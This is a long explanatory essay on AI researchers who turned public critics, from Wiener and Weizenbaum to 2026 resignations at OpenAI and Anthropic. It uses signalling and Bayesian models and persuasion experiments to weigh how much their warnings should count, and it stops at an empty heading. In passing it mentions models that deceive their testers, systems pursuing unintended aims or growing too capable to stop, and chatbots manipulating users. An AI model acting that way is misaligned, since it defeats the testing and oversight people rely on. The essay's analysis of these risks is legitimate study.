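# AI Builders Who Became Critics, and Their Effect on Research, Funding and Regulation

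## Who the insider critics are and how their effect can be judged

People who helped build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned about it since before the field had a name. In 1947 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose ideas on communication and control helped lead to AI, refused to send an aircraft company a paper that its engineers wanted for guided missiles. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and became one of AI's leading critics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks (programs that learn from examples using layers of simple connected units) underlies most current AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about AI's dangers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post that was viewed more than 115 million times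 within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

An insider critic is someone who helped build a technology, or worked for a company building it, and then publicly warned against it or against the way companies build it. A resignation alone does not meet this definition, because outsiders have to guess at the reason. For example, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The definition also excludes researchers who object only in meetings, though some of them may change more than an open letter does. Their objections leave few public traces, so any count of what insiders have achieved is probably too low.

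The press often calls insider critics whistleblowers. Strictly, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Coxon fits this definition only in part. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he mainly made public how serious his colleagues think the danger is.

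### Pioneers, employees and executives

Insider critics speak from three different positions. The first is that of the pioneer, a scientist whose ideas made the technology possible. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) explained that he refused to share such knowledge because he believed that spreading knowledge of a weapon makes its use practically certain. Pioneers tend to speak from a professorship or close to retirement, when their reputation no longer depends on an employer. They also tend to speak late, after other people have taken control of the technology.

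Employees have less standing but more recent knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, told senators that he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit and called for AI companies to be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such employees' knowledge of unreleased systems goes out of date within months of their leaving.

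Executives and founders who warn while still building are the oddest of the three, because they could act on their own warnings. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, cautioned in September 2026 that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That same week, OpenAI told journalists that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Combinations like this feed the suspicion of the science writer Philip Ball that talk of extinction serves the AI industry, which he says imposed the story (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

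Insider critics can change roles. Hinton, a pioneer, also worked for Google for ten years. The Decoder describes Anthropic's founders as former OpenAI safety researchers who left over safety concerns. They now run OpenAI's biggest competitor and issue their warnings as executives.

The usual terms for what insider critics do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that members of an organisation going wrong have essentially two responses: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means objecting from inside to try to fix it. AI critics often leave so that they can speak freely. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," Hinton said of talking freely about safety, in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*. But people who leave no longer take part in their colleagues' decisions about what to train.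 Two team leaders at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, chose voice and publicly backed much of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs. Voice can also end in dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, and they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Dismissal fits neither of Hirschman's categories because the employer makes the choice.

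Outside critics have no such ties. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that AI researchers' methods could not reproduce human understanding. James Lighthill, a British mathematician known for his work on fluids, surveyed the field for the Science Research Council, then the main public funder of British university science. The council's chairman wanted an author from outside AI, and Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. Both men thought the researchers were promising more than they could deliver. Insiders have more often worried that the machines will work, or work well enough for people to misuse them.

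### Two communities of critics

Insider critics of the past decade come mostly from two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety focuses on loss of control and catastrophe, which could come from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend or become too capable for anyone to stop. AI ethics focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance and bad working conditions. Each has at times accused the other of focusing on the wrong problems. When Hinton left Google, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in a story published by The Christian Science Monitor that people should ask whose needs come first in the discussion of risk, because existing systems harm some people more than others.

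The division between AI ethics and AI safety matters for judging effect because the two communities ask for different things. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, parted ways with the company in December 2020 in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A critic like her may want an audit for bias or a limit on a particular use, while someone worried about losing control of AI may want a halt to the training of stronger models. Governments can grant the first kind of request easily and piecemeal, so counting rules alone could overstate the effect of AI ethics critics, while counting headlines in 2026 would overstate that of AI safety critics. Some cases fall between the two. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's power to manipulate users, in the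 same week that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic warning of a world in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and CNN (2026) both treated the two departures as one wave.

From Wiener to the autumn of 2026 the best-known cases run as follows.

| Date | Critic, and what they built or did | Warning | Left or stayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Norbert Wiener: automatic anti-aircraft gun, theory of control | Missile research would serve to kill civilians | Stayed at MIT, withheld his work | Wiener |
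| 1976 | Joseph Weizenbaum: ELIZA | Computers should not make choices that need human judgement | Stayed at MIT | *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his book |
| Dec 2020 | Timnit Gebru: research on AI ethics at Google | Bias and other harms of large language models | Left; dismissed by her account, resigned by Google's | *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* |
| 2021 | Founders of Anthropic: safety research at OpenAI | OpenAI's handling of safety | Left and founded a competitor | The Decoder |
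| Mar 2023 | Yoshua Bengio: neural networks | Powerful systems need a six-month pause | Stayed at the University of Montreal | The Christian Science Monitor |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton: neural networks | AI may soon be more intelligent than people | Left Google | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo: forecasting at OpenAI | The company would not behave responsibly | Left | Kokotajlo |
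| May 2024 | Jan Leike: safety research at OpenAI | Safety had given way to "shiny products" | Left | Lichtenberg |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma: head of safeguards research at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Left | Entrepreneur |
| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig: research at OpenAI | Advertising and manipulation of users | Left | Entrepreneur |
| Jul 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies | AI development needs a mechanism for pacing it | Stayed | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
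| Sep 2026 | Jakub Pachocki: top scientist at OpenAI | The world is unprepared | Stayed, still building | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon: training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Left before his Anthropic shares vested | Nolan; Axios |
| Sep 2026 | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks: safety teams at Anthropic | No reliable way yet to control superintelligence | Stayed | Nolan |
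| Oct 2026 | David Robinson: transparency work at OpenAI | AI companies need safeguards like those of nuclear plants | Left | Constantin |
| Oct 2026 | Three safety researchers at OpenAI | Corporate interests come before safety | OpenAI dismissed them | ABC News |

Half of these cases date from 2026. This must be partly because the industry has grown and now employs many more people who could resign, and partly because minor protests from the 1970s have had fifty years to be forgotten.

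### Four effects, and whether they last

A warning can change public attention, the research agenda, funding or rules. Attention is the easiest to see, through views, news coverage and opinion polls. Changes in the research agenda, meaning what scientists choose to work on, appear in papers, posts and new laboratories. Changes in funding appear in grants, donations and investment. Rules include statutes, regulations and the binding policies that companies adopt for themselves.

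The four effects do not occur in a fixed order, and attention need not lead to any of the others. On 11 September, within days of Coxon's post, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". The article shows alarm among legislators, but no rule had yet resulted from it. Lighthill's survey was written for a funding council, which could change budgets without much public attention. Effects can also run against the critic's wishes. People who left OpenAI because they feared careless development founded a company that competes with it, and competition is one of the pressures Coxon complained about.

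The next test of any effect is whether it produced a lasting institution, meaning a body, law or research field that has its own staff, budget or legal force and survives the loss of public attention and a change of government. Hearings fail this test, and so do open letters, however many people sign them. A company's voluntary pledge fails as long as the company can drop it at will. An office created by presidential decree passes only if it still exists and has funding under a president of the other party. The test takes years to apply, so it cannot yet be used to judge effects that began in 2026.

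### Attribution

Attributing a change to a warning means showing that the change would not have happened without it. In an invented example, a famous scientist warns in January that medical chatbots will give fatal advice. In June one does, and several patients die. In November voters elect a government that had promised to regulate the technology industry. The following January parliament passes a law on medical chatbots, and newspapers credit the scientist.

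To judge the warning's effect, one can ask what would have happened without it. The deaths and the election might well have been enough to bring about the law. Together they opened a policy window, a short period in which an event or a change of power makes new rules possible. The warning may still have mattered in less obvious ways. The winning party may have written its promise after reading the scientist. Officials who needed a text quickly may have used one the scientist had drafted, in which case the law would have come anyway but with different clauses. Or journalists may have learned from the warning to see a scandal in what they would otherwise have reported as an isolated error. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

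The size of a warning's audience is also a poor measure of its merit, or even its novelty. In May 2024 Leike posted a resignation message that Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's. It drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg offers two explanations that have little to do with the message. The first is that between February and March 2026 American opinion turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, so Coxon's audience was already hostile to the industry. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A journalist's comparison like this cannot separate these causes from a third, the public support of colleagues who still worked at Anthropic.

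Lighthill's survey is the standard historical example of a critic's effect on AI research. According to the abstract of *What is science for?* (2020), its criticisms "have been held to be a major cause" of the dramatic slowing of AI research that followed. In that paper, the historian Jon Agar found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer before he wrote his apparently independent report. The Royal Society (2025) adds that the council seems to have been concerned about costs. If the council already leaned towards caution, the survey may have justified the slowdown more than caused it, and only the council's own papers could reveal that.

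The most useful records for judging the critics' effect are successive drafts of a law or policy, testimony, dated decisions, and grant documents that give the reason for a new programme. Testimony is the most visible but proves the least by itself. The transcript of Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 shows only that its members heard him. Coxon was due before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was by then weighing a package of AI bills, so his testimony could not have caused the package. It might still have changed a clause or a vote, and comparing the drafts from before and after the hearing would show any change to a clause.

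Dates can rule out a cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 9 September that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed barring "super-intelligent" models, so Coxon's post is unlikely to have prompted the proposal. But published accounts disagree on when the post appeared. Nolan dates it to Monday 7 September, PBS (2026) to Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, to Wednesday. If a bill was filed that same week, whether the post came first could depend on which date is correct.

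A citation is weaker evidence of a critic's influence than it seems. Legislators who already want a law quote a famous scientist to defend it, and officials who were persuaded by an argument may never mention its source. The best evidence is a change that can be dated. For example, one draft lacks a provision, a critic warns that it is needed, and a later draft includes it, preferably with a memo in between.

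## Why a builder's warning might deserve extra weight

A warning can change a draft law only if someone with influence over the drafting believes it. There is more reason to believe builders than other critics because builders have seen facts that outsiders have not, know enough to interpret them, and often lose something by speaking, a combination that is rare among critics.

The plainest reason is access to facts. Apaza and Chang (2017) write in *Whistleblowing in the World* that insiders know precisely what their organisations are doing, and that neither governments nor the public can get the same information from oversight systems. An employee of a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models of its time, may know how an unreleased model behaved in a test or which checks managers skipped before a launch. But this access adds weight only to what the critic discloses. A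 former employee who hints at terrible things under a confidentiality clause is asking to be trusted without evidence.

Expertise is the ability to see what the facts mean. Hinton had it in 2023 whether or not he had read Google's latest test results, and a professor who has never worked for a company can have it too. Expertise is a reason to listen to builders about AI, but not a reason to prefer those who warn to those who reassure. Yann LeCun, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

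Many insider critics stand out because they warn against their own interest. They lose money, status or friends, either because people heed the warning or because they spoke at all. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to make that sacrifice. Coxon, for example, left before his shares vested. The size of the sacrifice matters less than the difference between what a believer and a non-believer would be willing to give up. An engineer who has already accepted a better-paid job elsewhere loses little by adding a warning to the resignation letter.

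### Advice against the adviser's known leaning

A builder's warning can be informative even when the builder gives up nothing by making it. Theories of advice, which start from the observation that most advisers are biased, explain why. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision maker who wants only to choose well can have good reason to consult sources that share her own leaning, even when they are no easier to consult than others. Myers (1998) applied this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

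*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) turns Calvert's idea into a game that can be worked through with numbers. A policy maker must decide whether to approve a project without knowing its value, which is equally likely to be any figure between −10 and +10. An adviser knows the value but can report only "good" or "bad". The adviser also has a leaning, known to everybody, that works like a private bonus if the project goes ahead.

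An enthusiast with a leaning of +8 wants the project whenever its value is above −8, and so reports "good" nine times in ten. From that report, the policy maker can infer only that the value lies between −8 and +10, which is 1 on average. If the enthusiast reports "bad", the value must lie between −10 and −8, which is −9 on average. A habitual opponent with a leaning of −8 reports "bad" nine times in ten, and the average value behind those reports is −1.

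Suppose the policy maker leans slightly towards the project, at +2. When the opponent reports "bad", she expects 2 − 1 = 1 from going ahead, so she approves the project anyway. When the enthusiast reports "bad", she expects 2 − 9 = −7 and stops it. Neither adviser loses anything by speaking. The enthusiast's warning moves her because she knows the enthusiast would give it only if the facts were very bad. An adviser with a leaning beyond 10 in either direction would give the same verdict whatever the facts, so the effect would disappear.

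In the same example, a builder's reassurance deserves little weight. The policy maker would want to reject any project worth less than −2, but the enthusiast recommends everything above −8, so in three cases out of ten she approves a project she would have rejected had she known its value. Letterie and Swank found that the most useful adviser for her is one who shares her leaning exactly. In practice the best-informed people may have the strongest leanings, and in that case governments have to weigh an adviser's knowledge against their bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models this choice.

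Politicians can send signals of the same kind. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, asked why leaders often carry out policies they spent their careers opposing. Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist, opened relations with communist China. Menachem Begin gave up the Sinai peninsula after ten years of opposing the exchange of land for peace. In their model, a government knows more than voters about whether circumstances call for a policy. When a left-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters have less reason to suspect ideology and are more willing to conclude that circumstances require it. Moderate right-wing policies are still more likely under right-wing parties, but extreme ones become more likely under left-wing parties. The effect depends on the needed change being large and rare and on voters having to judge before they see the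 results, and warnings about future AI meet both conditions.

Outsiders cannot always tell why a builder has changed position, though. Cukierman and Tommasi's voters cannot fully distinguish a change in circumstances from a shift of power inside the party. Similarly, a resignation may follow a discovery about a model or a quarrel with a manager. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, add a further limit by separating questions of information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from questions of values, on which they could not. A builder's change of mind is good evidence on whether a company can control its models, but much weaker evidence on whether new medicines justify a small chance of disaster, because outsiders are as entitled as builders to decide that.

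Historians dispute the example that gave these models their name. According to the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*, the Chinese premier invited the Democratic senator Mike Mansfield in April 1971, before he invited Nixon, and Nixon then had Mansfield's trip delayed until after his own. Years earlier, Senator William Fulbright had proposed a public discussion of better relations and received 12,000 letters, most of them in favour. Nixon was following a shift in consensus that had already begun. This doesn't undermine the logic of the models, but it does suggest that insider critics, too, may get credit for a change of opinion that was already happening.

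There is better evidence that ordinary people discount predictable advice. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, using data on what individuals read and how they meant to vote. In their estimates for 2000, summarised by Brown University (2011), the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush, both easy to foresee, each won over fewer than 1% of the paper's readers. The Denver Post endorsed Gore, which their model gave only a 35% chance, and the Chicago Sun-Times endorsed Bush although Gore was the likelier choice. These more surprising endorsements each won over about 3% of readers, roughly three times as many but still a small share.

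### How far one warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a warning should change a listener's belief. A listener might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. An outside critic who tends to oppose new technology might warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the critic warns in 60 of those. The critic also warns in 360 of the 900 safe cases. So 60 of the 420 warnings are correct, and the listener's belief should rise from 10% to about 14%.

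An insider is much less likely to speak. Suppose the probability of a warning is 0.10 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. The insider then warns in 10 of the 100 dangerous cases and 9 of the 900 safe ones, so 10 of the 19 warnings are correct, and a warning raises the probability of danger to about 53%. Although the insider stays quiet in nine out of ten dangerous cases, the insider's warning is far stronger evidence than the outsider's, because the ratio between the two probabilities is 10 for the insider and 1.5 for the outsider.

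If this insider says nothing, belief falls only from 10% to about 9%, because employees have many reasons for silence besides a lack of danger. PSIC's *The Sound of Silence*, a paper for the Canadian commissioner who receives disclosures from public servants, lists a sense that speaking would be futile and fear of retaliation as the two main reasons public servants stay silent.

All these probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured how often AI researchers would resign in a world where AI was safe, and the result depends heavily on that figure. If the insider would warn with probability 0.03 in a dangerous world and 0.01 in a safe one, the same warning raises the probability that AI is dangerous only to 25%.

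### The selection problem

The calculation above applies to one insider whom the listener had in mind beforehand, but news reports feature whoever speaks out from a large staff. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, and each resigns in protest with probability 0.01 if the danger is real and 0.001 if it is not. The ratio for each employee is still 10. But the probability of at least one resignation is nearly 1 if the danger is real and 0.63 if it is not, so learning that "someone at the company has resigned in protest" should raise belief in the danger from 10% to only about 15%.

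A listener who knows the exact number of resignations can better judge whether AI is dangerous, because they would expect about ten if it is and about one if it isn't.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one resignation | almost 100% | 63% | 15% |
| Exactly one | 0.04% | 37% | 0.01% |
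| Exactly three | 0.7% | 6% | 1% |
| Exactly four | 1.9% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Exactly five | 3.7% | 0.3% | 58% |
| Exactly six | 6.3% | 0.05% | 93% |

On these figures a single resignation is strong evidence against the danger, because about nine more would be expected if the danger were real. The evidence starts to favor the danger at about four resignations. The share of staff who speak out therefore matters more than whether anyone does, and a newspaper that profiles one resigning researcher without saying how many colleagues stayed leaves out the more useful number. The size of the company matters too. Among 10,000 employees with the same probabilities, somebody will almost certainly resign in protest whether or not the danger is real, so the public learns nothing from the mere fact that somebody did.

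This model treats each employee's decision as independent, but in practice friends leave together and one public exit makes the next easier. Six departures from one close team may amount to only two or three independent judgements. Staff also differ in what they know, so the departure of a fifth of the safety team would be stronger evidence than that of a fifth of the sales department. Signing a petition is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so petitions can count more people. The employees' statement of July 2026 has far more names on it than any list of resignations, but a reader also needs to know how many people had the chance to sign and declined.

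Documents avoid the selection problem. If one employee releases the record of a failed safety test, the record is equally strong evidence no matter how many colleagues stayed silent. An insider who releases facts can therefore deserve more belief than fifty who express only alarm.

### Objections

Skeptics point out that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how to forecast its effects. An engineer who understands why a model deceives its testers has no special knowledge of how voters, armies or labour markets will respond to it. The natural reply is to give a builder's claim more weight the closer it is to the builder's own work. When Hubinger and Marks say that nobody yet has a reliable way to control superintelligence, they are describing the problem they work on. Estimating the probability of human extinction also requires knowledge of politics and economics, where the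 builder is closer to an informed amateur. Kokotajlo is a partial exception, since forecasting was his job.

Making a sacrifice to give a warning shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. If people who choose careers in AI safety would be nearly as alarmed in a safe world as in a dangerous one, their warnings are weak evidence of danger, whatever they gave up. Only a record of earlier predictions, or evidence that others can check, could show that their alarm depends on how dangerous AI is.

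Another objection, in line with Ball's suspicion, is that warnings about AI are advertising. A warning that a product may become powerful enough to end civilisation also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract investors and recruits. Rules written in response may also burden small competitors more than the company whose chief executive asked for them. An executive with these motives might issue the warning with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, so hearing it would raise someone's belief in the danger only from 10% to about 12%.

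This argument works against some warnings but not others, depending on who would lose if listeners acted on the warning. A general appeal for caution costs the speaker's company nothing, while a binding limit on training its next model could cost it billions. By this test, Pachocki's warning is weak evidence, because OpenAI went on training a stronger model. A departing employee who forfeits pay and asks for limits on the former employer offers stronger evidence, though some who leave still have something to gain, because they start competing companies or make careers as critics. If a warning is pure advertising, listeners should return to the 10% they started with, but not lower it, since companies also advertise things that are true.

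Converts may also exaggerate. Someone who has given up a career has a motive to believe that the cause was worth it, and the most dramatic claims get the most coverage. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but start from different beliefs. The further apart the beliefs, the harder the adviser works to find information, and the less of it the adviser discloses. A convert may therefore investigate thoroughly but leave out some of the findings.

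Listeners can correct for this. In the terms of Letterie and Swank's game, conversion changes the adviser's leaning. The first warning should count heavily because it comes from an enthusiast, but by the tenth the convert is a known opponent and should be given about as much weight as any other. The facts that the convert brought out keep their value. Colleagues who stayed can also check the convert's claims, since they have seen the same things and have reasons to contradict an overstatement. If they agree publicly, that is stronger evidence than another interview with the person who left.

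### From belief to change

People can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli complained that research on what makes whistleblowers succeed was "woefully absent". They defined effectiveness as the extent to which a wrongful practice ends within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the whistleblowing. Apaza and Chang cite a less demanding proposal, under which it is enough that the organisation opens an investigation.

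In Near and Miceli's theory, the outcome of whistleblowing depends on characteristics of the whistleblower, the person who receives the complaint, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing and the organisation. Power is the common factor. A whistleblower with standing and credibility has more of it, as does a recipient with the authority to act. Strong evidence and a clear breach of law make the complaint hard to dismiss, but an organisation that depends on the practice will resist however good the evidence. A recent review, described in CPA Academy's *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors*, sorts the research into almost the same categories.

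Under this theory, demands on AI companies that sound alike can differ in how much a company would lose by meeting them. It would lose very little by dropping the non-disparagement agreements that forbid former employees to criticise it, but it would have to give up its business to stop training stronger models. Many insider critics also object to legal practices, which the officials who hear their complaints have no power to stop.

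Apaza and Chang studied cases in Peru, South Korea, Thailand and the United States, and propose a partly different list of factors: reporting outside the organisation, media response, documentation, retaliation and legal protection. In all four cases the authorities punished prominent people, so the cases cannot show whether unsuccessful whistleblowers also reported outside the organisation and had good documentation.

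In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study based on more than two hundred interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon explained the timing of policy change through three largely independent streams. The first is the problems that officials notice, often because of a crisis or a new statistic. The second is the proposals that specialists develop for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of staff and the national mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change lets somebody join the three. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs and stressed that they need a proposal ready before the window opens. By this account, an insider critic can contribute to any of the streams, but a famous critic without a draft may achieve less than an obscure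 one who has spent years revising a bill.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers a less flattering explanation of how warnings succeed. People judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A striking event starts people talking, and two processes then reinforce each other. In an informational cascade, people who know little about the risk adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the belief to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Each endorsement makes the risk easier to call to mind, which leads to more endorsements.

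Kuran and Sunstein think people without information can reasonably follow others, and that cascades can force neglected problems into public debate. But if 10,000 people accept a claim because one researcher made it, the claim still rests on one researcher's judgement. Cascades can also stay inside a small group. Among colleagues who already fear catastrophe, a public warning may win admiration, so a critic who loses money by speaking can gain status. Kuran and Sunstein worried most about laws passed in alarm over minor risks, and they proposed insulating officials from public pressure through peer review and cost-benefit analysis. Insider critics, by contrast, usually want officials to respond faster.

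These theories have consequences that the record of insider warnings can support or contradict:

1. Listeners who know where a speaker's interest lies should move further when the speaker argues against it. If audiences respond to fame alone, the theory of biased advice may describe ideal listeners and few real ones.
2. Warnings that cost the speaker a great deal should carry more weight with officials than warnings from executives who continue to build. Legislators who quote both kinds interchangeably are not treating cost as a signal.
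3. Companies should give way on practices they can abandon cheaply and hold out on those at the centre of their business, even where the evidence about both is equally good.
4. New rules should cluster after elections, scandals and accidents, and their wording should come from people who had proposals ready. A warning that produced a law in a quiet year, with no such event nearby, would count against Kingdon.
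5. If cascades drive attention, its size should depend on timing and on visible endorsements more than on new facts, and near-identical warnings should meet very different receptions.
6. If insiders are responding to a growing danger, the share of staff who speak should rise. A rising number of critics with a constant share would need no explanation beyond the growth of the industry.

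## Experiments on who persuades

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people give extra weight to speakers who argue against their own interest. They usually divide people at random into groups, give each group a version of a message that differs in one respect, such as the speaker's identity, and compare their opinions afterwards. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the message or the speaker.

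### Speakers who argue against their interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a newspaper interview about how much power courts should have, given by either a convicted criminal or a respected official. The criminal persuaded hardly anybody when he argued for weaker courts, but he did about as well as the official when he argued for stronger ones. Textbooks still teach the result, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites it to explain why people trust a speaker with nothing to gain. But the criminal started with so little credibility that he could gain a great deal by surprising his readers, whereas Hinton already had plenty.

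Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) ran an experiment in which a political candidate criticised a company for polluting a river. Participants first learned something about his background or his audience. Those led to expect a pro-business speech thought him less biased, and moved further towards his view, than those led to expect an environmentalist one. Eagly and her colleagues argued that listeners ask why a speaker takes a position, and if his background and audience don't explain it, they conclude that the facts do. An AI company employee who publicly warns about the technology defies both kinds of expectation, because listeners would expect someone in that job to be optimistic and the employer to prefer silence.

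### A convert on genetically modified crops

By 1975 there were two small bodies of research on speakers who had changed sides. Donald Dutton found that speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy, and changed more opinions, than speakers who repeated their organisation's line. John Levine and Ronald Valle found that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drink. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, a 2019 paper by Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the case of a defector from an AI company.

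Their speaker was Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops and announced at a farming conference in 2013 that he now supported them. The team cut three videos from the recording of his talk and showed them at random to 727 American adults in spring 2017. In the first, Lynas only argued for GM crops. In the second, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on crops, and had gone back to read the literature.

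Afterwards viewers answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would eat it and whether they would support a ban. They also rated Lynas's honesty, his expertise and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales. The analysis split the effect of each conversion video into a part explained by the ratings of the speaker and a part explained by the ratings of the arguments.

| Video | Length | Viewers who said he had changed his mind | Rating of his arguments, against the first video | Effect on attitudes through the arguments | Effect on attitudes through his credibility |
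|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for GM crops | 1:30 | 54% | | | |
| Also mentions his conversion | 1:23 | 92% | +0.28 | +0.15 | about +0.01 |
| Also explains his conversion | 3:15 | 91% | +0.28 | +0.15 | about +0.01 |

The conversion videos therefore persuaded viewers mainly by making the argument seem stronger, and trust in the convert contributed almost nothing. Explaining the conversion at length worked no better than mentioning it. The effect was also small. In the team's main model, which covers 597 of the viewers, the two conversion videos come out about 0.08 and 0.13 ahead of plain advocacy on the attitude scale when all the paths are added together. Those gaps are about a ninth and a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ). The reported significance tests cover the path through the arguments, not this total.

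The paper's subtitle, *Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals*, claims more than the experiment could show. All three videos opened with a card introducing Lynas as the author of two books on climate change, so even the first group watched an environmentalist defend GM crops, and more than half of them believed he had changed his mind. The experiment therefore compared a conversion he stated with one that viewers could guess, which would hide much of any gain in trust. The conversion videos also raised and rebutted objections, a technique that makes arguments more persuasive whoever uses it. Separating the effect of the rebuttals from that of the conversion would have required another video, in which a lifelong supporter rebutted the same objections. Viewers also rated the arguments after giving their own opinions, so some may have rated them as strong because they already agreed.

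Lynas also moved from alarm to reassurance, and towards the scientific consensus, whereas an AI critic like Coxon moves from building to warning on a question that divides experts. Lyons and colleagues say that conversion might work differently in reverse. Only 8% of their participants claimed to know a lot about GM crops. If the finding carries over to AI critics, a former employee can be expected to persuade mainly by giving reasons, for example by describing which safeguard she used to rely on and what she saw that changed her mind.

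### Partisans who correct their own side

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that the speaker had a much clearer effect, as they described in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). In the main experiment, 1,338 Americans recruited online read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. One group read only the article. The other three also read a correction, which gave each group the same facts but attributed them to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

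The correction from a Republican worked best among Republicans and independents. It shifted their views on whether climate change is serious by up to 15% more than the same correction from a scientist. A Republican source had two advantages with Republican readers, because it shared their party and argued against the party's usual position. Democrats are a cleaner test because they do not share the source's party, and they also agreed more with climate science after hearing it from a Republican than from a Democrat, as the theory of biased advice predicts. The estimates for Republicans are based on few people, since Republicans made up only a fifth of the sample, or fewer than 70 per version on average.

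Americans also know where each party stands on climate. Most people don't know what position to expect from an AI engineer, so they may not realise that a warning from one is surprising. The audience most like Benegal and Scruggs's Republicans would be other engineers, who would see the critic as a colleague going against their own group.

### When experts ask for a policy

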